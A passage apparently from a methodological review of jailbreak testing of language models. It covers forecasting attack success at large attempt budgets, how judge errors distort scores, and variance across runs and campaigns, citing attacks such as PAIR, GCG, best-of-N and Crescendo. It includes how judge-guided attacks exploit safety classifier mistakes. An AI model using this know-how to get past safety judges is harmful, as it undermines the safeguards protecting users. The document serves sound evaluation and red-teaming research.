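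If the tester has already measured the ASR at n attempts, dividing the formula for N by the formula for n removes the constant:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored forecast. In a hypothetical example, an attacker achieves 60% of the goals within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If the standard error of α is 0.05, its 95% interval is about 0.30 to 0.50, which gives forecasts from 80% to 87%. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats the 60% as exact and the beta distribution as correct.

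A larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α indicates rapidly growing risk, which contradicts their formula.

The number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR is much harder to forecast. Rearranging the formula for the invented example gives 100 × (0.40/0.05)^(1/0.4), or about 18,000 attempts to reach 95%. Over the same interval for α, this estimate ranges from about 6,500 to 98,000. The three published forecasts of this kind, made from 200 attempts, were 466, 382 and 197, against true values of 484, 320 and 223. They missed by at most 19%, but none extended beyond about two and a half times the number of attempts already made.

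### How accurate the beta forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three attackers, two target models and two judges on 159 goals. They made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true curve, then used only 100 of them to forecast ASR@1,000.

The paper gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction. The 12 errors in the main results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right about that experiment, and 1.25 doesn't match any table. A later comparison of different budgets gives 1.8 points for apparently the same setting. All three figures are far below the 12.04 points for the plug-in formula, which is a poor choice for extrapolation.

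The average hides some larger errors. In five of the 12 combinations, the true ASR was above 98%. Across the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points and the largest was 6.05. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low.

These results also include a real example of two models swapping rank. The table below covers an attack that randomly alters the letters in a request. The average success per attempt is calculated from the fitted α and β, while ASR@1,000 was measured.

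| Judge | Target | Fitted α | Fitted β | Average success per attempt | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 2.10 | 13% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 16.16 | 3% | 88.0% |

With the HarmBench classifier as judge, Llama looks about three times as robust as GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt. The fitted curves cross near 50 attempts, and by 1,000 the attacker has achieved more goals against Llama than against GPT-4.1-mini. With the other judge, Llama starts with a larger advantage, but the two models are practically equal at 1,000 attempts.

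The forecast would have misled a tester who used the second judge. It predicted an ASR@1,000 of 82.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.9% for Llama, which made GPT-4.1-mini seem 6.3 points more robust when it was actually 0.6 points less robust. The forecast was 6.05 points too low for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.89 points too high for Llama, and because these errors were in opposite directions, they added up in the comparison.

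The beta distribution fitted adequately in nine of the 12 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues had a related problem fitting similar distributions to jailbreak data. On most models, only a small share of attempts, such as 1% or 10%, succeeded even for the easiest goals, so the researchers had to add a parameter for the highest success probability.

Goals that never break are a more serious problem. A beta distribution gives every goal some chance of breaking, so the forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase. For Model B in the invented example, a beta distribution that matches its average success probability and its share of goals unbroken after 100 attempts has α ≈ 0.06. The anchored forecast then rises to 30% at 1,000 attempts and 39% at 10,000, although the true value stays at 20%.

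Feng and colleagues offer an extended formula in which a share π of the goals never breaks, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a goal that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts. Two values of π may therefore fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Other researchers question whether the power law itself is right. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a formula with an additional exponential term:

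1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

If μ is zero, this is a power law with exponent ν. If μ is above zero, the exponential term eventually dominates, and attacks succeed on the remaining goals much faster.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes experiments that added attack text to harmful requests and sampled many responses. With weak attack text or none, success grew as a power law with the number of responses sampled. Strong attack text made the growth exponential on Llama-3.2-3B, but success on a stronger model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed a power law under attack. The paper reports broadly similar behaviour in models from three to 70 billion parameters.

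The proposed explanation is that without strong attack text, some goals have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, which produces the power law, whereas a strong attack gives even the hardest goals some minimum probability above zero. Once only the hardest goals remain, each further attempt succeeds on about the same fraction of those left.

Biroli argues that the exponent is never constant. In this account, the logarithm of the success probability is normally distributed across goals. Very hard goals then become rare faster than any power law allows, so the local exponent, the slope of the curve at a given budget, keeps rising.

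To test this, Biroli added random noise to two small Qwen models' internal representations of 400 harmful requests. For the seven-billion-parameter model, as scored by the stricter of two judges, the local exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. Under a true power law, it would have stayed constant. A rising exponent would also help explain why so many of the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues were too low.

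Biroli attributes the exponential growth to small sets of goals. Any finite set has a hardest goal, and once the attacker has probably broken all the others, the average follows the curve for that goal, which is always exponential. On the smaller Qwen model with the more lenient judge, this shift happened at about 110 attempts, though most of the apparent successes on the hardest goals were judging errors, which accumulate over repeated attempts.

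When Biroli took random subsets of the goals, each subset followed the general curve until its hardest goal dominated, and larger subsets followed it for longer. This is good evidence that the size of the goal list caused the exponential growth in that experiment. It is weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues, because Biroli tested random perturbations rather than strong attack text. Biroli also describes Halder and colleagues' finding as a change at large N. Their formula implies such a change when μ is above zero, but their main comparison is between weak and strong attacks.

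A tester could settle the question for a particular attack by adding goals of the same kind. If the exponential part then starts after more attempts, the original list of goals was too short. If it starts at the same number of attempts however many goals are added, the attack probably gives every goal some minimum chance of success.

### How far to trust an extrapolation

Biroli's formula gave better long-range forecasts than the alternatives. Using the first 100 variants, it predicted the share of goals unbroken at budgets up to 10,000. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, depending on the model and the judge, compared with 1.25 to 1.9 for the beta distribution and 1.4 to about 20 for the simple power law. If 10% of goals are really unbroken, a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.9 would be about 5% or 19%.

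Biroli's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per goal, three times as many as the 10,000 in the test it was predicting. The experiment supports the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that 100 responses per goal are enough to predict the results of 10,000, or that a tester could have saved any work.

Tests on realistic amounts of data support extrapolating about tenfold at most. Even within that range, one published forecast was off by six points, which is larger than many gaps between models. Beyond that range, the forecast depends increasingly on the tester's choice of formula, and there may be too few attempts to identify the right one.

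Testers can measure the forecast error on their own data by holding back some of their attempts. Suppose a tester has made 1,000 attempts per goal on two models and wants to forecast ASR@10,000. The tester draws 100 of the stored attempts at random, forecasts ASR@1,000 from them, and compares the forecast with the unbiased estimate from all 1,000. Repeating this with different random draws shows how much the forecast depends on which attempts were drawn. The tester should do this for both models and record the error in the gap between them, because errors of a few points can create a false difference, as in the example of Llama and GPT-4.1-mini.

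A forecast that passes this test at 1,000 attempts may still be wrong at 10,000. A forecast with a constant exponent will tend to be too low if the local exponent is still rising, and will be too high if many of the remaining goals never break. Comparing forecasts from several formulas helps reveal this uncertainty. If the formulas give different answers about which model is more robust, the tester shouldn't rank the models at that number of attempts.

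The tester should also hold back some goals if the conclusion is meant to apply to goals outside the list. Biroli fitted the curve on a random half of the goals and predicted the other half, repeating the split 20 times. Under the stricter labels, the typical error was a factor of 1.05 to 1.2. With the lenient judge on the smaller model, it was a factor of nearly 3, because one or two very hard goals determined the end of the curve. A forecast is therefore unreliable once only a few goals remain unbroken, even if the formula has fitted well until then.

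A tester can also check a forecast on simulated data, where the true answer is known. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several forecasts of success at 1,000 attempts this way. Simulating goals that the attack never achieves, or success probabilities that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, shows how badly the chosen formula fails when its assumptions are wrong.

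None of these forecasts applies to the steps of an adaptive attack. Biroli excludes attacks such as PAIR and GCG because each step depends on the ones before it. A tester can forecast the effect of more restarts by treating each run as one attempt, but has to measure the effect of a longer run directly.

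## Checking the judge separately for each model

Every point on a success curve, whether measured or forecast, depends on the judge's verdicts. If the judge makes different mistakes on two models' responses, it can make equally robust models look different or hide a real difference between them. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's errors on each model separately.

### How judging errors change the score

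Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, real successes add TPR · α to the score, and failures, which make up the other 1 − α, add FPR · (1 − α). This gives

expected score = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

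When attacks rarely succeed, the second term can be larger than the first. If 1% of attempts succeed and the judge detects all of them but also wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes, the expected score is about 3%, three times the true rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two models that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. The judge misses more of the successful attacks on the first model and counts more of the failed attacks on the second as successes. Checking only that the judge is equally accurate on both models would not reveal these differences.

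Real judges show the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful help, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, Claude Haiku looked more robust than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, which put the attack success rate at 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, but less robust under a language-model judge, which put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

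*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. When the attacker repeated the unmodified request, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The paper concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip, but its sample was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. Accuracy over all responses would probably be much higher.

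### Three judges on the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 goals. They used the same three judges as in their experiment with repeated requests: the keyword rule that looks only for refusal phrases, Huang and colleagues' classifier, and Qwen3-30B, a language model that used a written rubric to score whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

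The judges disagreed most about an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the responses back into English. Across the three models, this attack scored 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

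The classifier was sometimes stricter than the rubric-based judge. It found no successes for the attack based on a fictional scenario, while the rubric-based judge found a 37.3% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone can't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently and the study had no independent human labels.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models under PAIR:

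| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 looks the least robust under the classifier and the most robust under the rubric. But averaged over all eight attacks, the models rank in the same order under all three judges, with Llama 2 the most robust and Vicuna the least. The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 still varies by judge, at 29 points under keyword matching, 13 under the rubric and 3 under the classifier.

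Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of their differences are statistically significant, since they did not repeat the full experiment. That includes the reversal described earlier between the fictional scenario and the rewording attack, which they reported only under the rubric. The reversal might not hold under a different judge, because the classifier gave the fictional scenario a score of zero.

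Human labels confirm that judges can badly overcount or undercount harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless, so its score was about 1.17 times the true rate. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses, and the score from the least sensitive one was only about 0.07 times the true rate.

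### False positives add up over many attempts

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts a share f of failed responses, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it marks an unbroken goal as broken within N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per response, the chance of at least one false positive is 39.5% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. Small differences in FPR between models therefore have a larger effect on their scores as attempts increase. If the FPR is 0.1% on one model and 1% on another, and no attack succeeds on either, their expected scores after 100 attempts are about 10% and 63%.

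Missed successes usually matter less as attempts increase, because the judge has to catch only one success per goal. If three attempts on a goal succeed and the judge has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it will miss all three less than 1% of the time.

The 63% figure assumes that every goal is equally likely to fool the judge. If the same average error instead comes from 1% of goals whose responses always fool it, only that 1% is wrongly marked as broken, regardless of the number of attempts. The judge's errors may be closer to independent at a non-zero temperature, since it samples each verdict anew.

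Biroli checked how serious the problem was in a best-of-N experiment with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 goals on a small Qwen model. A blind human check of 500 responses included a sample from the 20 hardest goals. In that sample, almost all the successes counted by the more lenient judge were false, and these false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. If these errors were independent, the judge would mark about three-quarters of unbroken goals as broken within 100 attempts. After all 10,000 attempts, the lenient judge had marked every goal as broken, while a stricter judge left five unbroken and counting only responses that both judges flagged left 39.

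A false positive can also prevent a real success. Most automated attacks stop when the judge reports a success, so a mistake on the fifth attempt ends a run that might have succeeded on the twentieth. If a second judge later rejects the fifth response, the goal counts as unbroken even though the attacker never used the rest of its budget.

### When the attacker optimizes against the judge

Some attackers use the judge's scores to choose their next attempt. This steers the search towards anything the judge scores highly, including harmless responses that it mistakes for harmful ones. The judge's error rate on ordinary responses will then be lower than its error rate in the test.

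*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares the text search attack GCG with a version that includes a judge's score in the search. For each attack, the researchers measured how often a judge called JailJudge scored a real success higher than a failure among responses from Llama 3.1 8B. It did so 64% of the time for ordinary GCG and 48% of the time for the judge-guided version, where chance is 50%. This is only one judge on one model, but it is the pattern one would expect if the search exploits judging errors.

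Best-of-N attacks don't use the judge to write new attempts, but sampling many responses still gives the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest attack success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of counted successes that are real. That correction may be too harsh, because it ignores successes the judge missed, and because an attack with several flagged responses for a goal succeeds if any one of them is a real success. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

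Testers should use one judge to guide the attack and another to score the results. Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B for both in PAIR, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Adding a second judge doesn't guarantee independence, because judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three judges all got wrong. Agreement among judges therefore can't replace human labels.

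### Labelling a sample for each model and attack

To estimate the judge's error rates, a tester needs people to label a random sample of responses from every combination of model and attack. The labellers should not know which model or attack produced a response, or what the judge decided. They should use the same definition of success as the comparison. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Those labels would not suit a test of whether a model gives a poisoner real help.

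The labelled sample has to include responses that the judge did not flag, because labelling only flagged responses measures the judge's precision but not how many successful attacks it missed. In Biroli's check, only 14% of the responses that the lenient judge flagged were harmful, but so were three of 96 labelled responses that neither judge had flagged. There were 3.8 million such unflagged responses, so about 120,000 of them may have been harmful, four times the number of harmful responses that the two judges flagged. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 40,000 to 340,000.

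These figures imply that about 3.7% of responses were actually harmful. The lenient judge's 4.4% is close to that, even though most of the successes it counted were false. A judge's overall score can therefore be nearly right by accident and may be far off on the next model, so testers need to compare the labels response by response.

If flagged responses are rare, the tester can label a larger share of them than of the unflagged responses, but must then weight each group by its true size when estimating the TPR and FPR. At least two people should label part of the sample independently. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict. A single reviewer labelled the other 819, so there is little evidence about human error on most of the benchmark's labels.

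### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the expected score gives an estimate of the true success rate:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing. For the two models in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50%.

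The correction can make a comparison worse if the tester uses the same judge error rates for both models. With the judge's error rates on the first model, the second model's corrected score is (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, and the false gap between the models grows from 14 points to 23. Applying the average of the two models' rates to both also gives a gap of 23 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a test where a judge decided whether answers to biology questions were correct. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes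 the true difference but is too wide to be useful. The interval was this wide because TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, meaning the judge could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Error rates may also differ between the labelled sample and the test. In the labelled sample, the judge in the MLCommons benchmark missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. If these rates applied to the whole test, the judge would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of responses, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark reports only 18.65% unsafe responses under attack, which the correction would turn into −42%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the test than in the labelled sample, which came from a different mix of models, goals and attacks. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise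 but consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to each other. That depends on the errors being similar across models, and they acknowledge that the errors may vary.

### The extra uncertainty

A corrected score is less certain than the raw score appears to be, because the tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance, which is the square of the standard error:

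[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here s is the raw score on n responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes. The formula assumes independent responses and a labelled sample separate from the n responses. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies all three sources of uncertainty when the judge is poor. If attacks rarely succeed, (1 − α)² is close to 1 and α² is close to 0, so labelling more failures helps most.

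Suppose a tester collects 400 responses from each model in Chouldechova and colleagues' example and labels another 100 failures and 100 successes per model. The raw gap of 14 points has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it looks highly significant even though the models are equally robust. After correction, the expected gap is zero, with a standard error of about 8.8 points. The tester is now unlikely to conclude wrongly that the models differ, but would also struggle to detect a real difference of 10 points.

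With a judge this poor, human labels alone can give a more precise success rate than the corrected score. If the 200 labelled responses per model were a random sample, the success rate estimated from them would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 6.3 points for the first model's corrected score. The corrected score would be more precise with a much better judge. If the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%, and scored 10,000 responses, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

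Another method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled success rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ · (judge's score on all responses − judge's score on the labelled ones)

The tester chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example above, this gives a standard error of about 3.1 points for the first model. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable method when each model had its own labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates with their intervals and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

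### Checking the whole scoring procedure

If the comparison uses ASR@N, the judge's error rates have to be measured per goal. The relevant FPR is the share of truly unbroken goals that the full procedure, including response selection, marks as broken. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the keyword rule counted a goal as broken if any response passed, while the classifier judged only the response that a separate scoring model had picked. Two judges with the same error rate per response would therefore have had different error rates per goal.

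Measuring this directly with 100 attempts at each of 50 goals would require labellers to read up to 5,000 responses per model. A small sample of single responses isn't enough. If the judge's true FPR is 1%, a sample of 300 failures will contain no false positives about one time in 20, but at that rate the judge will still mark most unbroken goals as broken after 100 attempts.

When N is large, it is more practical to have a person check each success the judge reports before ending the run. If the success is false, the attack continues with the rest of its budget. This usually means reading a few responses per goal, and it removes the judge's false positives, except where the person makes the same mistake. The tester can then estimate how many successes the judge missed by checking a random sample of the responses it marked as unsuccessful, separately for each model.

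## Measuring how much results vary between attack runs

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker's score against the same model changes from one test to the next. Testers can reduce this variation by repeating the part of the test that causes it. Running the same goals again doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list of goals. If the attacker happened to find an unusually good trick during a campaign, testers need to run new campaigns, because adding goals to that one doesn't correct for the luck.

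### Three sources of variation

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because variances from independent sources add up. A measured attack success rate (ASR) has three main sources of variance:

- V(goal) reflects differences between goals, since some are easier to achieve than others.
- V(run) reflects differences between runs on the same goal.
- V(campaign) reflects differences between whole campaigns that affect all goals at once, for instance because the attacker learned something useful early on.

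Suppose a tester runs C campaigns on the same G goals, with R runs per goal in each campaign. Then

variance of the ASR = V(goal)/G + V(campaign)/C + V(run)/(G × C × R)

and the standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding goals shrinks the first and third terms, adding campaigns shrinks the second and third, and adding runs per goal shrinks only the third. A trick that helps on some goals but not others would add a fourth term. With one run per goal in each campaign, a tester can't separate that term from V(run), so the calculations below count it there.

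### An attacker that starts afresh on every goal

In an invented example, an attacker achieves 30% of 100 goals and carries nothing over from one goal to the next, so V(campaign) is zero. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Suppose 0.12 of this comes from differences between goals and 0.09 from differences between runs.

| Runs per goal | Standard error for goals of this kind | Standard error for these 100 goals only |
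|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| No limit | 3.5 points | 0 |

If the claim is about goals of this kind in general, repeating attacks on the same goals soon stops helping, because V(goal)/G stays at 0.0012 however many runs each goal gets. Testing 200 goals once each would give a standard error of 3.2 points, which is lower than any number of repeats on 100 goals could achieve. It would also take 200 runs, compared with 500 for five runs on each of 100 goals.

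If the claim is only about these 100 goals, V(goal) no longer contributes to the standard error, and repeats are very effective at reducing it. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 4.6 points, when the correct figure is 3.0. NIST likewise notes that, for ordinary benchmarks, the usual formula suits claims about a wider population of questions but gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed set.

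The average score doesn't show whether results vary mostly within questions or between them. In NIST's analysis, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one task, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores differed less between questions.

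To estimate the two variances, a tester needs at least two runs per goal. If p̂(g) is the share of R runs that succeed on goal g, then

V(run) ≈ average over goals of [R/(R − 1)] × p̂(g) × (1 − p̂(g))

V(goal) ≈ variance of p̂(g) across goals − V(run)/R

The subtraction in the second line is needed because luck makes goals look more different than they are. In the invented example with five runs per goal, the observed success rates would have a variance of about 0.138, of which 0.018 comes from luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested this correction on the gap between two models' scores on maths questions, with five answers per question. Without the correction, estimates of the variance between questions were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

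### An attacker that learns across goals

All of these calculations fail if the attacker reuses what it learns. Suppose that the outcomes of any two goals in the same campaign have a correlation of ρ. For a single campaign with one run per goal, the variance becomes

[p(1 − p)/G] × [1 + (G − 1)ρ]

With an ASR of 30%, 100 goals and a correlation of only 0.1, the second bracket equals 10.9. The standard error is then 15 percentage points, compared with 4.6 if the goals were independent, so the 100 goals provide about as much information as nine independent ones. A correlation of roughly this size would arise if half of all campaigns found a trick and achieved 45% of the goals, while the other half missed it and achieved 15%.

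In the earlier formula, V(campaign) is now 0.021, V(goal) is still 0.12 and V(run) is 0.069. Increasing the list to 1,000 goals would lower the standard error of a single campaign only from 15.1 to 14.6 points. The tester would have to run about 24 campaigns to reach the 4.6 points that the simple formula gives for one.

The campaign is therefore the unit of replication, meaning what a tester must repeat independently to get a valid measure of uncertainty. Biologists have the same problem when they treat pregnant animals and then measure the offspring. Pups from one litter are not independent tests of the treatment, and counting them as if they were is called pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed published studies of this kind and found that only 22% had clearly replicated the right unit, while 46%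 contained pseudoreplication.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) shows how much attack campaigns can differ. Tava trained the same attacker model three times with different random seeds, each time on 96 goals, and tested all three attackers on the same 26 new goals against the same unchanged target. Two-thirds of the way through training, the attackers succeeded on the first attempt at 92%, 38% and 58% of the new goals. At the end of training, the figures were 85%, 58% and 77%.

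The standard deviation across the three attackers was about 27 points at the earlier check and 14 at the later one. If the 26 outcomes had been independent, the standard deviation should have been at most about 9 points. These figures imply correlations between outcomes of roughly 0.3 and 0.06, so the invented value of 0.1 is not extreme. The attackers also differed in which types of attack produced their successes. By the end of training, presenting a request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for 79% of one attacker's successes and 32% of another's.

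How much results vary between campaigns also depends on which success probability the tester measures. With eight attempts per goal, all three of Tava's trained attackers achieved every goal, so their results no longer differed.

### Detecting a campaign effect

A single campaign contains no information about V(campaign), because whatever helped or hindered the attacker affected all the goals together. Resampling the goals on a computer doesn't help either. The tester has to run several campaigns and compare their total scores with what independence would predict:

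V(campaign) ≈ variance of the campaign scores − (average variance on one goal across campaigns)/G

In the invented example, the average variance on one goal is 0.09, so campaign scores would have a standard deviation of 3 points if the outcomes on different goals were independent. The actual standard deviation would be nearly 15 points. By contrast, the three runs of the automated attacker AMT-X described earlier had a standard deviation of about 6 points, and 42 independent outcomes could produce that much variation.

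Software for ordinary benchmarks may reasonably skip this comparison, because a tester can estimate the variation between repeats from the individual questions alone if their answers are independent. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five repeats, this question-level estimate had a variance 500 times smaller than the estimate from the spread of the total scores. But Wang notes that the method fails when one random seed affects all the questions. The question-level estimate would miss the campaign effect completely, so a tester whose attacker learns has to use the spread of the totals, even though it is much less precise.

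Three campaigns are too few to measure that spread well. If campaign scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes that AI agents write for themselves, shows how unstable such estimates can be. The study tested five models on each starting topic. Differences between topics appeared to explain 2% of the variance with three topics, but 69% with nine. The 45 runs on nine topics carried only as much information as 12 independent runs.

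Repeated campaigns are independent only if the attacker retains nothing from one to the next. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), automated attackers differ in whether they keep successful prompts, a trained attacker model, or a store of strategies and tools for reuse. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an attacker that uses lessons from earlier runs to guide later ones. If a tester runs such an attacker five times without erasing its memory, the five runs amount to one long campaign. If several models are tested in turn, the last will also face a more experienced attacker than the first.

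### What repeated verdicts measure

Monteuuis and colleagues ran one of the broadest studies of randomness in jailbreak testing. They tested four attacks (best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which works over several turns of conversation) on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges.

The researchers propose a stricter measure of success, which counts a jailbreak only if all k repeated verdicts are "harmful". When k rose from one to ten, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. For PAIR, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. They conclude that relying on a single verdict overstates success and that published ASRs are therefore too high.

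The fall doesn't support that conclusion, because requiring more harmful verdicts can't raise the measured rate. If the judge labels a response harmful with probability p, the chance of k harmful verdicts in a row is p^k, which is lower than p unless p is zero or one. A single verdict per response gives an unbiased estimate of the average p. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead estimates the average of p^10, and the gap between the two averages shows how inconsistent the judge's verdicts are on the same response.

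The stricter measure can also be less accurate than a single verdict. If a judge recognizes a truly harmful response 95% of the time, all ten verdicts will be correct only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A majority vote over the ten would almost always be right about such a response.

The judge's temperature had the largest effect. At a temperature of zero, the ASR was the same for every k, but at 1.0 it fell by 15 to 54 points under the stricter measure. The largest fall was for Crescendo, from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this as temperature inflating the ASR, but its results show a decrease.

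The flat curves at temperature zero also suggest that the judge re-read the same response each time. If the target had written ten new responses, some of them would probably have been harmless, and the curve would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The falls of 12 to 24 points therefore seem to reflect the judge's inconsistency, and are weak evidence of how reliably a jailbreak works when an attacker reuses it. A tester would need new responses from the target to measure that reliability.

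The comparison of five random seeds described earlier has a different weakness, its small sample of ten goals. With the invented V(run) of 0.09, a score on ten goals has a standard deviation of 9.5 points between runs, and the highest and lowest of five such scores would differ by about 22 points on average. The differences of up to 20 points in most configurations are therefore about what chance would produce. Even the largest difference, 50 points, would not be extraordinary if most of the goals had about an even chance of success. So the study can't show whether some attacks are more sensitive to the seed than others.

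The paper's error margins are also hard to interpret. Its formula assumes 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and treats all 5,000 results as independent. But the benchmark that supplied the prompts has only 100 harmful requests, and five runs on one goal are not independent evidence about other goals. In the invented example, two runs on the same goal have a correlation of 0.12/0.21, or 0.57, so five runs on one goal give about as much information as one run on each of 1.5 different goals.

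### Choices that affect every goal

Repeating the same judge's verdict also doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 responses to safety prompts, using several wordings of the instructions and repeated calls. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall score, while repeated calls with the same settings accounted for less than 0.5%.

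Like a campaign effect, the choice of judge can shift the results on every goal, and adding more goals does not average out that shift. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three wordings would almost halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging across judges can't remove mistakes they all share.

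Many published error margins reflect only some of these sources. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, reported margins mostly within three points. These margins appear to come from the spread across seeds on a fixed list of goals, so they apply to those goals but not to harmful requests in general. Messing recommends treating margins based only on reruns as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### Dividing a budget among goals, runs and campaigns

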